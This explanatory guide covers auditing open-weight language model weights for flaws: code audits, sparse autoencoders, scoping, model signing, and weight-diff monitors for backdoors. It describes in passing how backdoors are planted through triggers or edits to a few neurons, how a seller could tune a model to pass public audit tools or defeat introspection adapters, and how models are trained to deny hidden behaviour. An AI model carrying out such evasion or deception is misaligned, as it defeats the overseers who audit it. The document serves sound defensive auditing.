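# Auditing model weights for vulnerabilities

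## What a source-code audit does and what model weights contain

A language model is a very large calculation, and its weights are the numbers, fixed after training, that determine what it computes. Auditing the weights means examining those numbers, and the intermediate results they produce, for flaws that an attacker could exploit or that ordinary use would trigger. The idea comes from software security, where specialists read source code to find exploitable faults before attackers do.

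Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run, and wants to use it to read customer mail and draft replies. Someone may have trained the model, before the firm downloaded it, to behave differently whenever a certain phrase appears. A customer may also find a wording that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. If the download were a program, the firm could give the source code to a security company and get back a list of faults with instructions for repairing them. How much of that service can the firm buy for a file of several billion numbers?

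### The parts of a code audit

The firm's file is quite likely in a format called safetensors. In March 2023 EleutherAI, a research group, hired the security company Trail of Bits to audit the software that reads this format, the safetensors library of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Two consultants worked on the audit for a week. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings and is a good example of what a client receives.

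An auditor starts by reading the code, asking what each function assumes about its input and whether an attacker controls that input. The Trail of Bits consultants read mainly for data validation (whether the library checks a file before relying on it) and memory safety.

In static analysis, a program does part of the code review without running the code. The consultants used off-the-shelf tools that look for common mistakes in Rust, and wrote their own rules to flag places where the library would crash instead of returning an error. Another tool compared the library's dependencies with lists of known vulnerabilities. Such tools check every line quickly, but they find only the patterns that someone has specified.

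Fuzzing means running the code on large amounts of random or malformed input and watching for failures. Property testing, a related method, checks a rule that should always hold. In this audit, the rule was that saving a set of tensors (the arrays that hold a model's weights) and loading them again must return the same tensors, and the tool generated random sets to try to break it. The consultants also found that the library's existing tests executed over 87% of the lines of code but hardly touched the paths the code takes when a file is bad. An attacker would aim for those paths, so the consultants recorded the gap as a medium-severity finding.

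Auditors also compare versions to read only what has changed. Trail of Bits did this in April 2023, when it reviewed Hugging Face's fixes one by one. Attackers can also compare versions to find the vulnerability a patch fixed, then target users who have not installed it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat analysts think attackers may now be using AI to automate that comparison.

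Penetration testing means attacking the running system as an intruder would. The safetensors review did not include it, and this limited one of the findings. A script for converting older model files loads them in a way that lets a malicious file run any code on the machine. The consultants did not know whether Hugging Face ran that script on its own servers, or behind what protections, so they marked the severity as undetermined.

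What the client pays for in the end is the written finding. The first of the ten runs roughly as follows.

- **Location:** the function `Metadata::validate`, in the file `tensor.rs`.
- **Cause:** the function checks that the tensors lie end to end, but never compares their positions with the total size of the data, so anyone can append extra material to a file and the library will still accept it.
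- **Severity:** medium, with low difficulty for the attacker. One file could be valid in two formats at once, and two programs could load two different models from it.
- **Fix:** check the positions against the size of the data, and document how software should treat trailing bytes.

Trail of Bits demonstrated the trick with its own report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing four such files. By the end of April, the library rejected any file with extra data at the end. Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings. It also fixed the tenth, which concerned tensors with no elements, but reverted the fix because other libraries produce such tensors and their files would have stopped loading.

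Trail of Bits warns readers not to treat its findings as a complete list, since the work had a time limit and every tool has blind spots. The consultants also noted that the library does not check the individual values in a file, rated this as informational, and asked only for documentation. That is sensible for a file loader, but for the firm with the downloaded model it is a larger limit than the other two, because a file can pass every check in the library even if somebody has tampered with the model it holds.

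### Code auditing in 2026

Code auditing has changed considerably since that review, mostly because AI models now do much of the searching. Publicly recorded software flaws receive a CVE ("Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures") number. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted search. Attackers have exploited 1,363 of the year's flaws, or about 1.4%. That share has held steady while the total doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has risen. The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

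Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. The AI company Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software and tracks the results on a public dashboard. As of 2 November, the dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, 3,225 of them without an outside check, and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched.

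VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixed entries, based on the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that another 4,866 entries were listed as reported. Together these make 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total for reports, so the two sources disagree only over how many of the reported flaws count as fixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noticed the same mismatch in September, when the figures were 421 and 202. Depending on the count, between about 4% and 12% of the reported flaws have been fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that neither count includes flaws that Anthropic's industrial partners find and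 quietly patch in their own products.

Some of the delay comes from the reports. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Poireault. Garrity found that, among findings scored by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Searching now takes little effort, but deciding what a result means still takes a person who knows the software. An automatic search through a model's internals would probably face the same shortage of people who can interpret the results, and fewer people understand model internals than understand software.

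Flaws in code can be counted because they have specific locations. One entry in Anthropic's list, for the encryption library wolfSSL, is titled "Heap-buffer-overflow in sha.c:733". A maintainer can open that file, go to line 733 and check whether the report is right.

### What the weights contain

Reading a file of weights reveals less than reading source code. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Meta, has about eight billion weights, arranged in a few hundred large tables. Each table has a label that gives its place in the model, such as the layer it belongs to, but the individual numbers are unlabeled, and a value of 0.0137 in row 2,050 means nothing by itself. One has to run the model to see what the numbers do.

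Suppose the input is a customer's message containing the word "password". The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table with 128,256 rows. The row for "password" is a list of 4,096 numbers, which becomes the starting value of that token's residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer. Each token has its own stream, and each of the model's 32 layers reads from it and adds to it in two steps.

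The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer computes a query from the stream at "password", and a key and a value from the stream at each token up to and including "password". The better a key matches the query, the larger the share its value gets in a weighted sum. If the customer wrote "reset my password", information about "reset" can reach the stream at "password" this way. The layer does this 32 times in parallel, with different weights each time, and adds the combined result to the stream.

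Next comes a step that works on each token separately. The layer multiplies the stream by further tables of weights to get 14,336 new numbers, passes them through a nonlinear function that pushes many of them close to zero, and multiplies again to get back to 4,096. The 14,336 intermediate values are the layer's neurons. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing $\mathbf{x}_t$ for the stream at token $t$, the whole layer is

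$$\mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \text{Attention}(\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_t), \qquad \mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{a}_t + \text{MLP}(\mathbf{a}_t),$$

where MLP, for "multilayer perceptron", is the usual name for the step with the neurons. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Everything computed along the way, the neurons and the successive states of the stream included, goes by the name of activations. The weights stay the same for every input, and the activations are different each time.

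A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so an auditor generally cannot go down a list of neurons and find the one for, say, "the user is asking for someone else's data". Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that track a recognisable concept or function. A direction can involve thousands of neurons, and a model can have more features than neurons, which is called superposition.

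For example, two neurons can represent three features as long as the features seldom occur together. The activations of two neurons are points on a plane, and the three features can have directions $\mathbf{u}_1, \mathbf{u}_2, \mathbf{u}_3$, each at 120 degrees to the others. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is $\mathbf{u}_1$, and measuring it along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero gives the correct reading, with the first feature on and the other two off. If the first two features are active together, each reads ½ instead of 1 because each partly cancels the other. A model can use this arrangement because most concepts are absent from most sentences.

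For an auditor this is bad news, since the features are there but no list of them is. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the list. It is a small separate network, trained on a model's recorded activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, give its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

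$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, a list of $d$ numbers, and $\mathbf{z}$ is a much longer list of $F$ feature strengths. The smallest SAE that Assogba and colleagues used has about 65,000 features. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero, each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the reconstruction. Training balances keeping the reconstruction close to the original against keeping the number of active features small, often by penalizing the sum of the absolute values in $\mathbf{z}$. In the example with two neurons, an encoder and a decoder built from the three directions would reproduce $\mathbf{u}_1$ exactly but return only half of $\mathbf{u}_1 + \mathbf{u}_2$.

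An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect enough that Assogba and colleagues, who alter features while a model is running, add the leftover $\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}$ back in before letting the model continue. Anything in that leftover is missing from the feature list. The SAE also doesn't name the directions it finds. A person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature is strongly active and proposes a label, such as "requests to ignore earlier instructions", which may be wrong or too narrow.

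### What code has, and what weights have instead

A model lacks most of what the consultants relied on when they audited the safetensors library. The library's programmers gave its functions meaningful names, so a reader can tell from `Metadata::validate` what the function should do before reading its code. An SAE label is an outside interpretation of something the model has already learned.

The auditors also had a specification to check the code against, or could at least report that it was missing. Several of their ten findings concern questions the format's documentation left open, such as whether a tensor may be empty, and Hugging Face could settle those by documenting an answer. A developer can also specify how a model should behave, and some do at length. But "refuse harmful requests" does not determine the right output for every message a customer might send, so an auditor often has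 to argue that a behaviour is a flaw before arguing about its cause.

Model weights also have no equivalent of the faulty line of code that an auditor can point to. SAE features are the nearest substitute, but Assogba and colleagues found that effectively mitigating jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse) often meant adjusting tens to hundreds of features at once.

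The effects of a local fix are easier to check in code than in model weights, although fixes to code can also fail. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models write patches for six serious vulnerabilities, and the success rate was low. The patches often closed only some of the vulnerable paths or passed the tests without fixing the root cause, and some changed how the application behaved. Still, a programmer who alters a function can usually find out what calls it and test those parts. A weight in a middle layer helps process every token of every conversation, so there is no short list of things to retest. In experiments by Assogba and colleagues, safety gains tended to come with losses in how well the model followed ordinary instructions.

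Weights have advantages that source code often lacks, including gradients. For any number the model computes, such as the probability that its reply begins with a refusal, one backward pass gives the rate at which that number changes with each activation and each of the eight billion weights. An auditor can use these rates to work out how to change an input to raise or lower the number, whereas a fuzzer testing a program mostly learns which branches an input reached. However, text is made of whole tokens, so the gradient may point to a vector that lies between two words, and the auditor then has to search for real words near it.

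The other advantage is exact replay. A deployed program depends on clocks, networks, databases and the timing of other processes, so reproducing a failure can take days. A model's calculation depends on its weights, its input and the random numbers used to pick each next token, which the auditor can fix in advance. Graphics processors can round sums slightly differently from run to run, so reproducing every digit takes some care with settings. The auditor can record every activation behind a bad reply, then test a suspected cause directly by running the same input again with one activation changed and checking whether the bad reply goes away.

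Both advantages require access to the weights file. A firm that can reach a model only through a provider's interface is limited to black-box testing, sending inputs and reading outputs, and pays for every query. Neither advantage proves that nothing is wrong. No general method can prove that even for ordinary programs, some of which are obfuscated on purpose.

### Planted and unplanted flaws

All ten safetensors findings describe oversights. The consultants would have looked for malicious code in much the same way, because careless and malicious lines both appear in the source text, where a reviewer can read them. With model weights, looking for accidental flaws and looking for planted ones require different methods.

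A planted flaw in a model is usually a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker might add training examples that teach the model to recommend a particular supplier whenever a certain odd phrase appears, and to answer normally otherwise. The model then behaves normally in tests that don't include the phrase, and the firm has no reason to try it. An auditor can still compare the model with the version from before the change, if a trustworthy copy exists, and can search for the trigger, since the behaviour depends on something definite.

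Neither comparing a model with an earlier version nor trying to recover a trigger helps much with flaws left by ordinary training, of which vulnerability to jailbreaks is the best known. Assogba and colleagues divide jailbreaks into attacks that wrap a harmful request in a template and attacks that rephrase it entirely, often with the help of another language model. They applied twelve published attacks to each of 808 harmful requests, choosing only attacks that had worked at least 30% of the time on one or more of the models in their study. An earlier version of the same model may well share the weakness these attacks exploit, in which case comparing the two reveals nothing, and the attacks are worded so differently that there is no single trigger to recover. Other flaws left by ordinary training need no attacker, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever the customer asserts.

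The line between planted and accidental flaws is not always clear. Someone who wants a model to misbehave can train away part of its ability to refuse, and the result may look like poor safety training. A developer can also unknowingly train on poisoned text from the web, which creates a flaw that the attacker intended and the developer did not. The firm that uses a model for customer mail has reason to worry about both kinds, and a search that would catch the odd phrase can easily miss a flaw that a clever customer could exploit.

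## Setting the scope of a weight audit

The firm with the customer-mail model needs to agree on a scope with its auditor before anyone opens the model, because the right tools depend on which flaws worry the firm most and on what it can supply besides the model file. The scope covers which flaws the auditor will look for, who could have altered the weights and when, what the auditor will have access to, whether a trusted earlier version exists, and what will count as a finding.

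An auditor can start by asking what an attacker could control. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists four possibilities in its taxonomy of attacks on generative AI. An attacker with query access can only send the model messages, as any customer can, so the flaw to look for is a jailbreak. An attacker with resource control can change documents the model reads while it works and hide instructions in them. An attacker with training data control can add examples that plant a backdoor, and one with model control can modify the weights.

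The firm would have to worry about jailbreaks and hidden instructions even if it had trained the model itself. Poisoned data and altered weights are a risk only if someone had the opportunity to tamper with them. The scope therefore needs a history of the file: who trained the original model, who fine-tuned it (trained it further for a narrower job), who converted or compressed it afterwards, and who hosted the download. This history will have gaps. For example, some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST points out that attackers may be able to buy the domains and replace the content.

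### A provider's own pipeline and a stranger's checkpoint

A company that sells fine-tuning receives training examples from a customer, trains its own model on them, and hosts the resulting model without releasing the weights. The customer may be malicious, and the examples may look harmless. But the company has the original checkpoint, the examples and the training logs, and it knows nobody else has edited the weights.

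The mail firm is in a worse position because its checkpoint comes from a stranger, who could have trained it on anything, edited any weight directly, and kept revising it until satisfied. If the audit tools are public, the stranger can also run them first and upload only a version that passes.

A disagreement in 2026 depended on this difference. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) present an adapter, a small add-on that gets a fine-tuned model to describe in plain language what it has learned. They designed it for checking many fine-tunes of one base model. In one test, they imitated an attack on a fine-tuning service by training nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally on plain text. For seven of the nine, the adapter's reports revealed at least once that the model had stopped refusing.

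Another team then showed that someone who controls the weights can defeat the adapters without visibly changing the model's behavior. When they asked Shenoy about it, they learned that the two groups had different attackers in mind. Shenoy's group was thinking of customers who supply only data to a provider, while the other team was thinking of an untrusted seller who supplies a checkpoint to a buyer.

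Both groups can be right, because a success rate describes the models in the test. Suppose a tool catches 60 of every 100 bad models from a provider's pipeline. The provider can expect something like that rate to continue, although a clever customer might find training examples that produce a model the tool misses. The figure means very little for the buyer, because a seller who has the tool can find out which 40 models it misses and sell one of those. Shenoy and colleagues did include models trained to deny their hidden behavior under questioning. That is a harder test, but the training prepared the models for questions and not for an adapter.

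NIST groups public fine-tuning services and openly available weights under "model control", since both let outsiders modify a model's parameters. That category is too broad for a weight audit. The auditor should specify in the scope whether the attacker could set the weights directly or only influence them through training examples, and then check which of these cases each tool's tests covered.

### Access and the reference checkpoint

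Access is usually labelled black-box, grey-box or white-box, but these labels don't always fit. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines white-box access as covering the weights, the training data and configuration, and the pipeline that produced the model. Grey-box access covers the surroundings of a deployed model, such as its logs and prompts, but not the weights. An auditor who has the weights but no information about the training data can compute every activation and gradient, yet fits neither definition. A scope is clearer if it lists what the auditor will receive.

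*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs each kind of model access with an amount of information, from black-box access with minimal information up to white-box access with comprehensive information. It suggests that the lowest level might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. A buyer who receives only the weights has white-box access but minimal information.

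The scope of an audit also depends on the time available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns audits of leading AI companies, proposes a scale on which "limited assurance" takes a few weeks and mostly uses access through a provider's interface. "High assurance" takes several years, with white-box access and the authority to examine any area of concern. A two-week audit of a downloaded checkpoint has the model access of a high-assurance audit, but because it is so short, the confidence it can support is probably closer to limited assurance.

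The auditor will also want a reference checkpoint, an earlier version to compare the model with. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) uses such a comparison to detect whether someone has removed a model's ability to refuse. The result depends on the reference being genuine, so Hurtado wants proof of its origin, such as a file fingerprint signed by the publisher. The uploader's word isn't enough, because the uploader may have tampered with the model. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance shared by New Zealand's NCSC and the cyber agencies of seven other countries, gives a similar warning about test data, that the comparison is invalid if the reference data is compromised. If no trustworthy reference exists, the auditor should record this in the scope, because it rules out every method that needs one.

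### Scanning the file

Platforms such as Hugging Face scan the files they host for malicious code, but these scans are not a security audit of the model itself. Many models come in Python's pickle format, which can run commands on the user's machine as soon as the file loads. Chhabria, in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, reports that roughly 45% of popular Hugging Face models still use pickle. The scanner Chhabria describes checks over 42 file formats for unsafe loading behavior and known software vulnerabilities, without running the model.

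Scanning a model file for malicious code is worth doing, but it doesn't show what the model has learned. A backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers, and loading them does no harm. The mail firm's safetensors file contains no executable code, so it could pass the scan and still recommend the wrong supplier whenever the trigger phrase appears. ModelAudit's feature list also includes a "weight distribution analysis", which Chhabria doesn't explain. Unusual statistics might suggest that someone has edited a file, but they wouldn't show how the model answers a customer.

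New Zealand's NCSC treats malicious code in model files and poisoned models as separate risks. It also describes malware hidden in pieces among the weights. File scanners should still check for this malware, because the pieces do harm only when something reassembles them and runs them as a program. NIST says that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that detecting poisoned models takes new approaches, including methods that examine a model's internals. The audit's scope should therefore list the file scan as a separate task with its own result.

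### What a signature proves

A buyer also needs to know whether the files are the ones the publisher released, and a digital signature can show this. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the table of tokens, so the software lists all the hashes in a manifest and signs it with the publisher's private key. The buyer checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models this way.

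A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this list and that the files have not changed since. The buyer still has to find out whose key it is, because the OMS format accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, which anyone can create.

A signature does not show that a model is safe. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, states in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A seller can plant a backdoor before signing the model. An honest publisher can also unknowingly sign a bad file, because an insider could tamper with the model between training and release. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, and sees value in signing again at publication.

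Publishers can sign a model's hashes and also statements about the model. In CoSAI's terms, a provenance claim has the form "identity A attests that model X came from process P with inputs I", and a property claim might give a test score. An auditor with a good provenance record could fill in much of the file's history. The signature doesn't prove that the claim is true, but it ties A to the claim, so anyone who finds it false can stop trusting A.

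For the mail firm, signing is probably most useful for the reference checkpoint, because the firm already trusts the developer and only needs to know that it has the developer's file.

### Testing the deployed setup and the audit tools

Auditors can easily end up testing a slightly different model from the one the client will run. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. To fit it on a smaller machine, people often round the weights to 4 bits each, which reduces it to about 4 gigabytes. This rounding, called quantization, changes nearly every number in the file. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that a model can pass its checks at full precision and still misbehave after quantization.

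Model files with matching hashes can behave differently on different hardware. Processors round numbers slightly differently, which is usually harmless but can change a model's output. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) reports image models that gave conflicting predictions on different Nvidia processors, and *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, reports a language model that behaved differently on an Nvidia processor and a Mac. The scope should therefore name the number format, processor and software the client will use, and the auditor should repeat the behavioral tests on that setup.

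The auditor's own tools need checking too. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a lot of computing power, so auditors often download one that someone else trained. A bad SAE can give misleading readings, and if the auditor inserts it into the running model, it can also change what the model does. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tampered SAE can make an untouched model misbehave while several of the usual quality scores barely change. An auditor can get the SAE from a known source, check its signature if it has one, and compare the model's replies with and without the SAE inserted.

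### Deciding what counts as a finding

Most tools for examining weights produce leads, such as a suspicious feature, a high score, or a sentence describing what the model may have learned. Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapters have a high false positive rate and tend to report behaviors from their training examples even when a model lacks those behaviors. Hurtado recommends reviewing a flagged checkpoint rather than automatically rejecting it.

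A sensible policy is to count behavior as a finding only if the auditor can reproduce it and it breaks a rule the client wrote down beforehand. For the mail firm, one such rule might be "Never reveal one customer's order to another", which an auditor can test.

The scope should also include the number of times to run each test, because a model's output is partly random. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 20 runs, an auditor has an 88% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 10% of the time, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that occurs 1% of the time. The 1% failure may well matter to a firm that answers thousands of messages a day.

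The severity of a vulnerability depends on what the surrounding system lets the model do. NIST advises treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the harm its outputs can cause. For example, a bad draft from the model is less serious if an employee reads every draft before it goes out.

### A scope statement for a clinic

A fictional skin clinic wants to buy a fine-tuned model that sorts referral letters by urgency. Its scope might read as follows.

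| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and use | An eight-billion-weight model from a small vendor, who says it is a fine-tune of a well-known open-weight model. It reads each letter and proposes "routine", "soon" or "urgent". A nurse confirms every rating. |
| Flaws sought | Planted: a word, name or phrase that changes the rating for no medical reason. Unplanted: instructions inside a letter that the model obeys, and patient details that it repeats from its training data. |
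| Outside the scope | General medical accuracy, which the clinic's doctors test separately, and the clinic's network. |
| Who could have altered the weights | The vendor, or anyone with access to the vendor's systems, at any time before the vendor signed the files. The auditor assumes that this person knows the public audit tools. |
| Access | All weights, activations and gradients, for two weeks. The vendor has declined to share the training data. |
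| Reference checkpoint | The original open-weight model, downloaded from its developer, with a signature that the auditor has verified. The auditor will not use the copy that the vendor offers. |
| File checks | A scan for malicious code and a check of the vendor's signature. The auditor reports both separately and does not count either as evidence about the model's behavior. |
| Test setup | The 4-bit version, on the clinic's own workstation, with the software the clinic will use. |
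| Audit tools | One SAE from the original model's developer. The auditor verifies its hash and compares the model's replies with and without it. If a tool's tests covered only models from a provider's own pipeline, its alarms count as leads and its silence counts for nothing. |
| What counts as a finding | Adding medically irrelevant text to a letter changes the rating in at least 10 more runs out of 100 than without the text, or the model repeats a real patient's details even once. The auditor records the input, the settings and the replies. |
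| Severity | High if the flaw can turn "urgent" into "routine", because the nurse may not reread a letter marked routine until the following week. |

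## Comparing a model with a trusted earlier version

Programmers often start reviewing a new version of a program with a diff, which lists the lines that changed. The skin clinic's auditor can do something similar, because the scope includes a verified copy of the original open-weight model. Both files have the same tables, with the same labels and dimensions, so a short script can subtract each number in the original from its counterpart in the vendor's version.

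A code diff is useful because it is usually short. A bug fix might change five lines out of fifty thousand. Fine-tuning, however, typically changes nearly every weight it trains by a small amount, so subtracting the earlier version's weights from the new version's produces billions of small, unlabeled numbers. The auditor then has to work out which changes matter and what they do. Researchers call this work model diffing, and they apply it to activations and outputs as well as to weights.

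### Where the changes are

Each step of fine-tuning adjusts every weight a little, in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the model's error on the current examples. Over thousands of varied examples, this produces small changes throughout the model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reviews research finding that fine-tuned models' weights stay close to the originals and that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing circuits.

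Editing weights directly to add a behavior, such as recognizing a trigger and forcing a particular reply, requires large changes in a few places because a few neurons must produce the whole behavior. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor this way by changing fewer than ten neurons. The company now advises organizations to compare a model's weights with those of its stated original before they first use it and whenever they update it. A large change to a small number of weight vectors is the warning sign.

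Averaging the changes across a layer can hide an edit to a few neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix that maps a layer's neurons back to the residual stream has 14,336 columns, one for each neuron. Suppose fine-tuning changes each column by 1% of its length, and an attacker changes ten columns by 100%. The average change is then 1.07%, which looks like ordinary fine-tuning. If the auditor measures each column separately and sorts the columns by the size of the change, the attacker's ten are at the top.

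Sorting helps the auditor decide where to look first, but a broad, even change doesn't show that a model is safe. An attacker can plant a backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, which changes the weights broadly. Legitimate changes can also look concentrated. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, restricts the change in each table to a few directions, although those directions usually involve many columns.

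A publicly stated change to a model could hide another change. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse. All of them differ from their originals, so a difference alone can't show whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

AI agents may be able to do some of the sorting. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier agents can identify anomalous weight edits. Reliable detection still requires the original weights, according to Pogorelec's article.

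### Finding the main directions of change

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) look for weight changes concentrated in a few directions, even if those changes are spread across many neurons. Their method uses the two weight matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one for the attention output and one for the neurons' output.

The first step is the subtraction. Here is a table with only four weights:

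$$W_{\text{base}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.00 & 0.30 \\ -0.20 & 0.70 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{post}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.60 & 0.50 \\ 0.35 & 1.30 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.60 & 0.20 \\ 0.55 & 0.60 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All four weights have changed, by similar amounts, and nothing stands out. The second step is a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the difference as a sum of simple parts:

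$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \mathbf{u}_i \mathbf{v}_i^{T}.$$

Each part responds to one input direction, $\mathbf{v}_i$, and adds something to the output along one direction, $\mathbf{u}_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that response. All the directions have length 1, and within each set they are perpendicular to one another. In the example,

$$\Delta W = 1.00 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} + 0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

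The first part is four times as strong as the second. For the input (0.8, 0.6), the new table adds (0.6, 0.8) to the old table's output, while for (0.6, −0.8) it adds only (0.20, −0.15). So fine-tuning mainly changed this table to push the output towards (0.6, 0.8) for inputs that resemble (0.8, 0.6).

Training tends to give a backdoor its own direction. Each training step changes a table by the product of an error signal and the table's input. If a trigger phrase produces nearly the same input every time, these changes add up along one $\mathbf{v}$. Zhong and Raghunathan show that training a single table on one fixed input, for any number of steps, produces a difference with exactly one part.

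The third step is to keep the 20 strongest output directions from each table, or 40 from each layer. Keeping more than the first few helps. In one backdoored model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it ranked twelfth in its table.

The last step is to run the fine-tuned model and measure how closely each token's activation $\mathbf{a}$ points along each direction $\mathbf{u}$, using the cosine similarity

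$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{u}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{u}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert}.$$

Suppose two ordinary messages produce the activations (2, −1) and (1, −1). Their similarities to (0.6, 0.8) are 0.18 and −0.14, so the normal range for that direction is −0.14 to 0.18. A message with the trigger then produces (1, 2), which has a similarity of 0.98. The monitor flags this message because its similarity is far outside the normal range. The monitor can do this without having seen an example of the trigger.

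Ordinary messages sometimes fall outside the range too. If $n-1$ ordinary messages have set the range and the next one comes from the same kind of traffic, then along each direction it has a $1/n$ chance of being the highest so far and a $1/n$ chance of being the lowest. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most $2t/n$. This bound is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 messages, and it falls as traffic accumulates.

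### How well the monitor works

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They used ten models published by other researchers and 45 checkpoints from their own training runs, covering nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the conversations with a trigger, without prior exposure to any such conversations. The false-positive rate was below 1% on both ordinary chats and a standard set of exam questions.

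The ninth result was much worse. For a LoRA model with three alternative triggers, the monitor flagged only 27% of prompts before the model began to reply and 67% of conversations by the end. Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary chats that set the normal ranges. But when they repeated the test with rarer words, the share of conversations flagged by the end only rose to 70%, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

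Even so, the monitor did far better than BEAT, a black-box alternative, on the five models whose makers had planted the backdoor through poisoned human feedback. BEAT checks whether adding a message to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. With false positives set at 2%, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts, while the weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7% on each model. BEAT had trouble with innocent instructions, such as a request to summarize the passage above, because they can also stop a refusal.

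Another set of tests used models that developers had fine-tuned to forget a topic. The monitor flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful requests to a model trained to answer them with nonsense. The figure was only 36% for a model with hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge removed. The false positive rate stayed below 2%.

Most of the biology knowledge was still in the model. The attempt to erase it had lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 63.7 to 31.2. When Zhong and Raghunathan edited the model's activations during a run to remove the directions they had found, the score rose to 56.2. An auditor could use the same technique to check a vendor's claim to have removed knowledge from a model.

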